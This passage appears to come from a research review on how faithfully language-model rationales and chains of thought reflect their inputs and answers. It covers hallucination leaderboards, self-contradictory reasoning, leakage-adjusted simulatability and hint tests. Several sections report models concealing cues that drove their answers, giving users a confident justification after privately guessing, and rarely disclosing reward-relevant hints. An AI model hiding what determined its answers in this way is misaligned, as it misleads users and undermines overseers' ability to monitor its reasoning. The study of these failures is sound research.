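The models sometimes failed to give a valid quotation. This happened in at most 4.3% of replies on MultiRC, SciFact and WikiAttack, but on Evidence Inference it happened in 40.3% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo and 25.0% from Gemini. The comparison of evidence and labels leaves out these replies, although a made-up quotation would be one of the clearest warnings for a reader.

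*Precision* is the share of the quoted evidence that people had also marked. These are the average precision scores, out of 1, when the models quoted before choosing a label:

| Dataset | GPT-4, right label | GPT-4, wrong label | Gemini, right label | Gemini, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| SciFact | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| WikiAttack | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
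| Evidence Inference | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| HealthFC | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Precision was lower with wrong labels in all ten comparisons. For GPT-4, the difference was statistically significant on every set except HealthFC. Elbakian and Carton put more weight on the F1 score, which combines precision with *recall*, the share of the marked evidence that the model quoted. But several of Gemini's F1 scores are higher than its precision and recall allow, so precision is the safer measure here.

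The large differences on SciFact and WikiAttack probably come partly from the scoring. Many items have nothing to quote, because the abstract doesn't address the claim or the comment is harmless. If a model labels a harmless comment as an attack and quotes words from it as evidence, both the label and the evidence are automatically wrong. GPT-4's recall supports this explanation, since it was almost the same for right and wrong labels on both sets. Ye and Durrett's synthetic questions had a similar built-in link between wrong answers and wrong evidence.

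MultiRC and Evidence Inference are better evidence, and they show a real but smaller difference. So the 2022 finding still holds in stronger models, but in a weaker form. An answer given with bad evidence is more likely to be wrong, though how much more likely depends heavily on the task.

Good evidence is again less informative about whether an answer is correct. In 17 of its 41 errors on MultiRC, GPT-4 cited most of the right evidence, and it still answered wrongly when the prompt pointed that evidence out. It had found the relevant sentences but misunderstood them. The 2022 result on HotpotQA was similar, with about half of the wrong answers having a grounded rationale.

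A poor match with the human-marked evidence can also be harmless. GPT-4 missed much of this evidence in 150 HealthFC cases. In 97 of them, it chose the right label both when the prompt pointed out the marked evidence and when Elbakian and Carton deleted it from the document. The rest of the document must usually have contained equally good evidence.

Training a model to give better answers also doesn't guarantee that it will give better evidence for them. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three small models to choose better labels and asked them which words of the input mattered. On e-SNLI, Llama-3-8B became much more accurate, but the agreement between the words it chose and those that people had marked fell from 43.1 to 30.0 out of 100. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against evidence, the same model's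 agreement rose from 28.8 to 32.6, still below the 33.9 that picking words at random would have scored.

### How often models misstate ordinary documents

The most direct measurements come from summaries. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting unsupported statements, asks models to summarise articles using only the information in each article. A second model scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with its source, and a score below 0.5 counts as an error.

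Leading models eventually did too well on the first version of this test. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that many had error rates below 5% by December 2024. Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some up to 32,000 tokens long, and published new results soon after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a different test, FaithJudge, which covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data. Here a language model judges the replies. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists results for twelve models. The table compares some of the error rates from the three tests:

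| Test | Model | Errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Older articles | GPT-4o | 1.5 |
| Older articles | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.6 |
| Older articles | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3 |
| FaithJudge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3 |
| FaithJudge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7 |
| FaithJudge | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 9.8 |
| FaithJudge | GPT-4.1 | 11.9 |
| FaithJudge | o3-mini | 12.5 |
| FaithJudge | GPT-4o | 15.9 |
| FaithJudge | Qwen2.5-72B | 20.7 |
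| Newer articles | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3 |
| Newer articles | Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6 |
| Newer articles | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 | over 10 |

GPT-4o's rate is ten times as high on FaithJudge as on the older articles. So it makes no sense to compare two models using rates from different tests, or to quote a rate without naming the test.

These rates also include more than outright contradictions. A summary can fail by adding something the article doesn't mention, even if it is true, and FaithJudge also counts replies that don't properly carry out the task. Vectara, however, leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise.

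Longer articles led to more errors in Vectara's test. Models may lose track of details in longer articles, but part of the increase may come from longer summaries, since the instructions limit a summary to a fifth of the article's length. If each sentence had a 1% chance of containing an error, about 5% of five-sentence summaries and 18% of twenty-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

An automatic judge can also grade answers by its stored knowledge instead of the text. Sun and colleagues describe a passage claiming that people can treat toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the expected answer, based on the passage, was yes. A model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o marked this as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less (kappa 0.79) than the graders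 agreed with each other (0.90).

Google's FACTS benchmark also has a part that tests whether answers keep to a long document. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, where higher is better. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score about the same, so the benchmark gives little reason to prefer one over the other for work with documents.

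### Whether longer reasoning helps

The leaderboards give conflicting results for reasoning models. On FaithJudge, the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 have the three lowest rates in the published selection. On the newer articles, Vectara found error rates above 10% for several well-known reasoning models, while the much lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* ranked GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode first among 37 models, but its ranking covers factual errors as well as consistency with the context.

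Differences in the articles and judges used may explain the conflict. Reasoning models also differ from other models in much more than how long they reason. DeepSeek-R1 and V3, its predecessor without reasoning training, offer a closer comparison. Vectara's *Deepseek R1 hallucinates more than Deepseek V3* found that R1's hallucination rate on the older articles, 14.3%, was much higher than V3's.

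The cleanest way to test the effect of reasoning is to vary its amount within a single model. *HalluWorld* (2026) did this with questions about simulated grid worlds whose true state the researchers know. GPT-5.5's error rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and at the highest setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% with the most, and its largest increase was on questions about causes, from 19.7% to 27.1%. More reasoning therefore didn't help either model overall, but this result may not carry over to questions about documents.

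*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) tested the effect of chain-of-thought prompting on real documents. It scored an OpenAI model's summaries on eight datasets with AlignScore and SummaC, two automatic measures of consistency with the source. With chain of thought, the average AlignScore fell from 72.2 to 60.9, but the average SummaC score fell only from 34.1 to 33.0. The two measures moved in opposite directions on seven of the eight datasets. On summaries of book chapters, for example, AlignScore fell from 98.4 to 67.0 while SummaC rose from 27.4 to 38.3. Because the measures disagree so often, it remains uncertain whether reasoning makes summaries less consistent with their sources.

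### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

The summary tests score only the finished text, so they can't show whether a mistake was already in the chain of thought. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, looked at both. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on false documents about psychology, economics and health. They used only questions that all five models usually answered correctly without a document.

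One question is about a man with a stab wound who needs fluid drained from around his heart. The false document recommends draining the space around the lungs instead. An answer that followed the document without comment would be grounded in the text but dangerous, so Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models pointed out the conflict.

In the multiple-choice version, each model wrote a justification of two to four sentences and then an answer. A reasoning model can therefore produce two rationales, a long chain of thought and a short justification for the user. On most of the question sets, the models chose the document's false answer more often than not, and only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict. Those that mentioned one usually accompanied the correct answer, but some models, most noticeably Gemini and Qwen, sometimes pointed out the conflict and still chose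 the false answer.

Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their chain of thought than in the justification, so the part that users normally see sometimes omitted a problem that the chain of thought had identified. Claude mentioned conflicts far more often in the justification than in its chain of thought. A person checking only the chain of thought would therefore underestimate how often Claude warns the user and overestimate it for the other three.

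Luo and colleagues then asked the models to use the false documents in realistic tasks, such as updating a hospital's emergency protocol. The models pointed out the conflict almost every time when the document was wildly implausible, but only about a quarter of the time when it was most plausible and a reader would find its errors hardest to spot. Raising the stakes from personal notes to an official protocol made little difference to these rates.

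## Rationales that do not support the answer

A rationale can agree with everything in the input and still give no reason for the answer. It may only repeat the answer, discuss something irrelevant, or support a different answer. Published rates of such failures range from about 1% to 60%, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a failure.

### Rationales that repeat the answer or miss the point

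Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, checked 100 randomly chosen rationales that GPT-3 had written for StrategyQA questions. They found that 42% added no new information and 37% did not justify the answer.

*SCOTT* gives an example of each. For the question "Can a Bengal cat survive eating only pancakes?", with the answer no, GPT-3 wrote, "A Bengal cat cannot survive eating only pancakes." For the question of whether material from an aloe plant is sometimes enclosed in petroleum-derived products, with the answer yes, GPT-3 wrote that aloe is a plant, and that plants consist of cells, cells of molecules, and molecules of atoms. This is true but has nothing to do with packaging. A relevant reason would be that shops sell aloe gel in plastic bottles.

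Like InstructGPT's rationale about the dog playing outside, the pancake rationale is consistent but gives a reader no reason to believe the answer.

The prompts in this check already contained the right answer, followed by "Why?". GPT-3 only had to justify that answer, so the figures don't measure how often its own answers and rationales disagree. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether any rationales had both faults, so the share with at least one could be anywhere from 42% to 79%.

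They later had three annotators judge 100 rationales by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model that also had the right answers in its prompts. With greedy decoding, 65% of its rationales added information and only 48% supported the answer. These figures are rough, because the annotators did not agree very well (kappa 0.26). One rationale is about whether the writer Sam Harris worships the god Shiva. GPT-NeoX wrote that Harris is a Hindu and that Shiva is a Hindu god, and concluded that Harris does not worship Shiva. The conclusion matches the answer in the prompt, but the reasons support the opposite answer.

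### Why the results for arithmetic looked better

Wei and colleagues got a much better result when they read 50 chains of thought with which LaMDA 137B had correctly solved GSM8K problems. They judged all but two to be logically and mathematically correct. (Their appendix counts only one exception, the problem about the penguins.)

Wei and colleagues were fairly lenient in judging rationales. In one problem, Grandma Jones cuts five pies into eight pieces each, 14 pieces remain at the end, and the question is how many the guests took. LaMDA wrote that the guests ate 14 pieces, so 40 - 14 = 26 were left, and answered 26. The answer is right, but according to the rationale the guests took 14 pieces. Wei and colleagues accepted this as correct math with "inverted semantics", though a stricter reader would call it ungrounded and inconsistent.

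They also read 50 chains of thought that had led to wrong answers, and sorted them by what it would take to correct them:

| Fault | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation only | 8 | 3 bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose: 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 |
| Wrong number in an equation | 16 | 15 hours a week for 50 weeks: 15 × 30 |
| One missing step | 22 | Two recipes have 20 and 40 instructions, and the model gives 40 as the total |
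| Larger errors | 54 | Of 110 coins, 30 more are gold than silver, and the model takes 110 - 30 as the number of silver coins |

The first three rows make up the 46% that Wei and colleagues call almost correct. In all four examples, LaMDA's answer is the number its chain of thought arrives at. These rationales contain mistakes, but they support LaMDA's answers.

In the audit, a right answer was a good sign of a sound rationale, but this does not mean that sound rationales were common. LaMDA solved only 14.3% of GSM8K, so if 48 of every 50 chains that reached the right answer were sound, about 14% of all its chains were sound and reached the right answer.

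Luck probably explains much of the contrast with commonsense questions. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of questions, answers all of these correctly, and guesses on the rest. If the questions are yes-or-no, it also gets half of the other 70% right, so 54% of its right answers (35 of every 65) come with an unsound rationale. If the answer is a number that the model has a 1% chance of guessing, the share is only about 2%. Wei and colleagues also warn that wrong reasoning was much more likely to lead to a right answer on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

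Luck can't explain the results in *SCOTT*, though, because GPT-3 was given the answers. A better explanation is that commonsense answers depend less on written steps, as GPT-3's nearly unchanged accuracy on StrategyQA suggests, so the rationale may contribute nothing. It is also harder to judge whether a commonsense rationale supports its answer than whether an equation gives the right number, because readers can reasonably disagree about how much of the argument the rationale may leave unsaid.

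Multiple-choice questions add another chance for error, because the model has to convert its conclusion into a letter. One CommonsenseQA question asks what you are waiting alongside in a reception area. LaMDA's rationale was that only people wait with you there, but its answer was (e), "hotels", instead of (d), "people".

### Contradictions in simple sentences

Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, looked for such failures in questions that people find very easy. The model reads a sentence and has to say whom or what it refers to at a certain point, usually with a pronoun. WinoBias and WinoGender use sentences about people's occupations to test for gender stereotypes, while WinoGrande tests more general common sense. Liu and colleagues call a reply self-contradictory in three cases:

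- **Right reasoning with a wrong answer.** A guard was a big fan of a writer "because he was the best at writing romantic novels". The model explains that the guard admires the writer's novels, and then answers that "he" is the guard.
- **Wrong reasoning with a right answer.** An analyst ran into an attendant who kept raising his voice with customers. The model correctly answers that "his" refers to the attendant, but its only reason is that "his" indicates a man.
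- **Reasoning that contradicts itself.** A cleaner got mad at a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt". The model says that the farmer brought the dirt, but then argues that "she" must be the cleaner, since the cleaner is the one who got mad.

Liu and colleagues tested three models on 50 questions from each set, with and without six worked examples in the prompt. These are the percentages of self-contradictory replies when the answer came before the reasoning:

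| Model | Worked examples | WinoBias | WinoGender | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 28 | 60 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | Six | 32 | 26 | 18 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 48 | 42 | 24 |
| Mistral 7B | Six | 50 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Opus | None | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Six | 10 | 2 | 4 |

They report a similar pattern when the reasoning came first. The samples are so small that a single reply changes a rate by two points, but Claude 3 Opus clearly did better than the other two models. Measuring only accuracy would have missed much of the problem. GPT-3.5 answered 86% of the WinoGender questions correctly without worked examples, so at least 46% of its replies must have combined a right answer with faulty reasoning.

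However, many of these replies contain no contradiction in the ordinary sense. In one example, an analyst walked to a cashier "because she needed to make a deposit". The model's rationale is that the analyst needed to make a deposit, so "she" is the analyst. Liu and colleagues classify this as begging the question, because the reasoning assumes its conclusion. Like the rationale about the Bengal cat, it repeats the answer without supporting it.

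This fault accounts for most of GPT-3.5's cases in a larger sample, which used six worked examples and 353 WinoBias sentences of each kind. The rates below are calculated from the published counts, and the last column excludes replies that only begged the question.

| Model | Sentences | Self-contradictory (%) | Without circular reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Match a stereotype | 56 | 11 |
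| GPT-3.5 | Go against a stereotype | 37 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | Match a stereotype | 32 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | Go against a stereotype | 46 | 33 |

Without circular reasoning, GPT-3.5's rates are much lower and nearly the same for both kinds of sentence. Mistral still did far worse on sentences that go against a stereotype. In 45% of its self-contradictory replies to these, it interpreted the sentence correctly but never connected this to the right person. (Liu and colleagues also sorted the WinoGrande replies, but print identical shares for both models, which is presumably a mistake.)

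They then tested three automatic ways to find the self-contradictory replies. In the first, they gave the model the question and its own reasoning without the conclusion, and flagged the reply if the model's answer changed. In the second, they asked GPT-4 for a simple verdict, and in the third, they had it check for each kind of fault separately. On GPT-3.5's replies to sentences that go against a stereotype, the methods had F1 scores of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.52, respectively. Four computer science students averaged 0.67 on a sample of 150 replies to such sentences.

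Even the best automatic score is poor. Of GPT-3.5's 353 replies, 129 were self-contradictory, so a program that flagged every reply would have had a precision of 0.37, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.54, slightly above GPT-4's. The students' score is also low, given that two co-authors agreed closely when they applied the same categories (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). The students may have struggled with the unfamiliar definitions as much as with the replies.

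### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Another approach is to test whether a rationale helps an observer guess the model's answer. The observer, called the *simulator*, can be a person or a second model. A model is *simulatable* to the extent that the simulator guesses its answers correctly.

An obvious problem is that a rationale can simply state the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say a rationale *leaks* if the simulator can guess the model's answer from the rationale alone. "A Bengal cat cannot survive eating only pancakes" would almost certainly leak. Leakage isn't always a fault, because a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI.

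Their score, LAS, therefore treats leaking and non-leaking rationales separately. Let x be the question and r the rationale. Let s(x, r) be 1 if the simulator guesses the model's answer from both and 0 if it doesn't, and let s(x) be the same for the question alone. Then:

LAS0 = average of s(x, r) - s(x) over the rationales that do not leak

LAS1 = average of s(x, r) - s(x) over the rationales that leak

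LAS = (LAS0 + LAS1) / 2

A single rationale scores 1 if it turns the simulator's wrong guess into a right one, -1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. One question asks when people buy products more, and the answer is "economic boom". The human-written rationale is only "being able to use", which repeats one of the wrong choices. The simulator guessed correctly without this rationale and wrongly with it, so the rationale scores -1.

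Here is an invented example with 100 rationales:

| | Leaking | Not leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rationales | 80 | 20 |
| Right guesses from the question alone | 56 | 12 |
| Right guesses from question and rationale | 80 | 9 |
| Average difference | 24/80 = 0.30 | -3/20 = -0.15 |

LAS is (0.30 - 0.15) / 2 = 0.075, or 7.5 points. If leaking and non-leaking rationales were counted together, right guesses would rise from 68 to 89, an apparent gain of 21 points, even though the non-leaking rationales made the simulator's guesses worse.

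The adjustment makes a large difference on real data. Hase and colleagues tested several fine-tuned models on CommonsenseQA, using T5-Base as the simulator. One model chose an answer and then wrote an explanation for it. Given the questions and explanations, the simulator guessed 92.3% of this model's answers, compared with 90.1% of human answers when given human explanations. By this measure the model's explanations were slightly better than the human ones, but their LAS was -1.3, while the human explanations scored 14.7.

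LAS has its own weaknesses. If a rationale reveals the answer, the simulator will nearly always guess correctly, so LAS1 mostly measures how hard the answer was to guess from the question alone. So a rationale that only restates the answer to a hard question can still raise the score. LAS also weights the leaking and non-leaking groups equally, whatever their size, so on e-SNLI the 3% of human explanations that don't leak affect the score as much as the other 97%.

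LAS also doesn't match human judgement very well. Three of the co-authors took the simulator's place for 600 items, and their scores for single rationales correlated with the simulator's at only 0.29. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations did not match LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. This is a reason for caution about plausibility ratings, such as those that Marasović and colleagues collected for GPT-3, since readers may be giving higher ratings to rationales that make the answer obvious.

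Researchers also use the name LAS for different calculations. In *SCOTT*, Wang and colleagues calculate it as the simulator's accuracy with the rationale minus its accuracy without it, and don't separate leaking rationales from the others. In the invented example, their version would give 21 points instead of 7.5, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

### Reasoning models that answer against their own reasoning

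A reasoning model may write several pages of reasoning before a one-letter answer, and the two don't always match. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, measured this in transcripts of safety tests, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. It looked for answers that went against the reasoning's conclusion or ignored points it had raised, and also for reasoning that was incoherent, absent or too thin to have led to the answer. These are the percentages of inconsistent transcripts in two of the tests:

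| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended moral questions (MORU) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions about stages of training (SAD) | 15.0 | 26.0 | 7.0 |

DeepSeek's rate was 17% on another set of multiple-choice questions, about a model's potential for persuasion. Santano suggests that some models shorten or abandon their reasoning when the answer is only a letter. This is plausible and would fit LaMDA's mistake with "people" and "hotels". But the tests also differ in subject, so the format may not be the cause.

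Gemini's 26% is particularly uncertain because Google's service provides only a summary of the model's reasoning. A summary may omit the step that led to the answer, or give too little detail to support it, even when the full reasoning does support the answer.

Santano tested the judge on 60 transcripts, many of them edited to make the reasoning and answer disagree. The judge had a recall of 0.71 and labelled none of the five examples of contradictory reasoning as contradictory, so it may miss some real cases. It raised no false alarms on 15 consistent transcripts, but 15 are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent, which could account for rates as low as 1%.

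Other researchers have found lower rates by looking only at right answers. *Beg to Differ* (2025) compares reasoning and answers in several languages and reports mismatch rates mostly below 10%. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, the rates on public relations questions include 2.4% and 6.1%. Mismatches may be more common among wrong answers, which these rates exclude.

Training may make the problem worse. *CORA* (2026) examines image-reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers. Mismatches between their rationales and answers persisted throughout training and often became more common. They were more frequent in mathematics and visual puzzles than in simple perception tasks. In LaMDA's arithmetic, by contrast, right answers nearly always came with sound reasoning. A likely reason is that the image models' training, like R1-Zero's, mainly rewards correct answers.

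When the model's final answer differed from the one its reasoning implied, the final answer was right more often. A user who replaced the model's answer with the one its reasoning supports would therefore be wrong more often. The model must have reached the better answer in a way its reasoning doesn't show.

A model can also hide from the user that its answer has a weak basis. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) describes a reasoning model that writes in its chain of thought that it guessed, then gives the user a seemingly well-reasoned explanation for choosing option C. That explanation may support the answer, so comparing only the two would not reveal the problem.

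*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) suggests that an open mismatch between rationale and answer may be one of the less common problems. It compares a model's replies to a question and its reverse, such as whether one thing is larger than another and whether it is smaller. Sometimes a model gave the same reasoning both times but failed to switch between yes and no. More often, it changed the facts about the things it was comparing. Checking each rationale against its answer can catch the failure to switch, but it will miss the changed facts if they support the answer.

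## Rationales that leave out what decided the answer

A rationale can agree with the text and support the answer but still omit what decided it. For example, a model that answers no to nearly every question about visiting somewhere omits that tendency when it cites only a museum's closing day. Readers can't detect the omission from the rationale alone, so researchers introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether the model mentions it.

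### The hint test

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a cue that points to one answer but should not matter, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B when given the cue, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the rationale gives the cue as a reason.

In an invented example, a model answers a hard chemistry question 100 times without the remark about the professor and 100 times with it.

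| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that answer B | 10 | 50 |
| Of these, replies that cite the professor | 0 | 12 |

Of the 50 replies, 12 mention the professor, so the simplest acknowledgement rate is 24%. But the model sometimes chooses B without the cue. If the cue never makes it switch away from B, about 10 of the 50 replies could have occurred without the cue, and at least 40 depended on it. So at least 28 replies followed the cue without mentioning the professor.

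Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a score that includes this correction. Let p1 be the share of replies that give the cued answer when the cue is present, p0 the share when it is absent, and m the share of the cued answers whose rationale cites the cue. Then, if p1 is larger than p0:

R = (p1 - p0) / p1

M = min(1, m / R)

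In the example, R is (0.5 - 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.8 and M is 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.3. R is a lower bound on the share of cued answers that the cue influenced. The true share may be higher, so the model may be less open than M suggests. The score also describes the replies only as a group, since nobody can tell which 10 of the 50 would have been B anyway.

### Suggested answers and stereotypes

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of questions that earlier language models did poorly on. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the prompt suggested an answer. When these cues pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 points. The models often wrote reasoning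 that supported the wrong answer, and they systematically failed to mention the cues.

The first of these cues is a particular concern for prompted self-rationalisation, because someone who writes a few worked examples could create such a pattern by accident. The model would then pick up the pattern along with the style of reasoning, and its rationales would not show this.

Turpin and colleagues also asked the models questions about two people from different social groups. The models tended to give answers that matched a stereotype and justify them with other details, without mentioning the stereotype.

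In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a similar effect in job applications. They gave Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the same résumé under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Chains of thought almost never mention bias based on gender or ethnicity. But the name affected which points the model raised about the résumé, and some of these points strongly affected the decision. For example, the model was more likely to reject a candidate after remarking that a previous job was more senior. A rationale can therefore leave out the name's influence even if every statement in it is true of the résumé.

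### Hint tests on reasoning models

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Claude's developer Anthropic, ran the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and the graduate-level science set GPQA. Young (2026) summarises the results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning for correct answers improved the rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training made a model rely more on hints to earn its reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

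These rates are low, but older kinds of model probably did worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested a cue in which a black square marks the right answer in the worked examples and a possibly wrong one in the new question. When the square changed a model's answer, the best model without reasoning training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mentioned the square 3% of the time. The rates for reasoning models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google were 17%, 25% and 35%.

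Young extended Anthropic's test to 12 reasoning models whose developers have published the parameters. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. One hint, which moved the wrong answer to position (A), caused only 186 switches, and Young left it out of the main analysis. These are the results for the other five:

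| What the hint claimed | Switches | Acknowledged, stricter scoring (%) | Acknowledged, looser scoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
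| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

For the stricter scoring, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought depended on the hint. For the looser scoring, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement, then three other models judged the replies without a match. If a model writes that the professor favours B and then argues for B on other grounds, the looser method counts this as an acknowledgement, but the stricter one may not.

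Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, meaning the hints about the professor and the earlier conversation. But with the looser scoring, models acknowledged the professor hint most often. The conclusion therefore depends on whether mentioning an influence counts as acknowledging it, or whether the model must also admit to relying on it.

Chance may also help explain the low rate for the earlier conversation. Each model answered each version of a question once, so some switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, and a model cannot acknowledge a hint that had no effect on it. If a tenth of the answers would have changed anyway, and a third of those changes landed on the hinted option, chance would produce about 200 switches per hint, which is a large part of 650 but a small part of 3,232.

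With the stricter scoring, the models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), found that the scoring method can also change a model's rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the looser method and seventh with the stricter one.

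DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in *Lie to Me*, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A figure such as "39% faithful" therefore applies to one set of hints and one way of scoring, not to R1 in general.

Young also searched the chain of thought and the final reply separately for words from the hint. On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the models were prompted to select exactly one answer, so many of the replies may have been too short to explain anything. Either way, a user who saw only the reply would usually not have known about the hint.

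### How openness changes during training

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested published versions of OLMo-3 from several stages of its training. The cue was a block of data, placed above the question, that listed a wrong answer. Each version answered the same 100 questions, 20 times each.

After fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, the model followed the cue in 19% of replies and did not disclose this in 43% of those. After the next stage, which trained it to favour some replies over others, the rates were 15% and 57%. After reinforcement learning, they were 10% and 51%. Multiplying each pair gives the share of all replies that followed the cue without disclosing it: about 8%, then 9%, then 5%. When the final model followed the cue, it disclosed this less often than the first model did, but it made fewer undisclosed errors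 overall.

The early version often described the conflict openly. In one reply, it wrote that its own calculation gave C but it would go with B because of the attached data. The next version was more likely to look for a new derivation that led to the cued answer and present it as its own insight. This is post-hoc rationalisation, even though the rationale came before the answer.

The OLMo-3 replies also show that concealment is hard to define. In 76% of the final model's concealed cases, the chain of thought mentioned the attached data. Often it discussed a neighbouring entry, the share of people who had supposedly solved the question, without crediting the listed answer.

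### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

Ordinary prompts rarely contain a professor's guess or a leaked answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* therefore uses plainly worded questions to look for influences that a model's rationale doesn't mention. It uses 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, where the right answer is yes to one and no to the other.

One pair of questions compares the Ajay River, in India, with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 replies. One of those replies gave the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 replies. The reason given in the printed example was that "south of" has no meaningful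 sense for places on different continents, although the model had used the hemispheres to answer the reverse question.

One such contradiction could be an accident, so the researchers set three conditions. Each model answered every question ten times, and its accuracy on the two questions in a pair had to differ by at least 50 points. Its answers to all questions of the same kind, such as those about which place is further south, had to lean towards yes or no by at least five points. Finally, the question it did worse on had to be the one whose right answer went against this lean. These are some of the shares of pairs that met all three conditions:

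| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04 |

These rates are shares of all pairs, while a hint test counts only the replies that the hint influenced, so they are not directly comparable with the hint-test rates, which look much worse. In the invented chemistry example, most of the replies that follow the cue don't mention it, but such replies make up only 28 of all 100.

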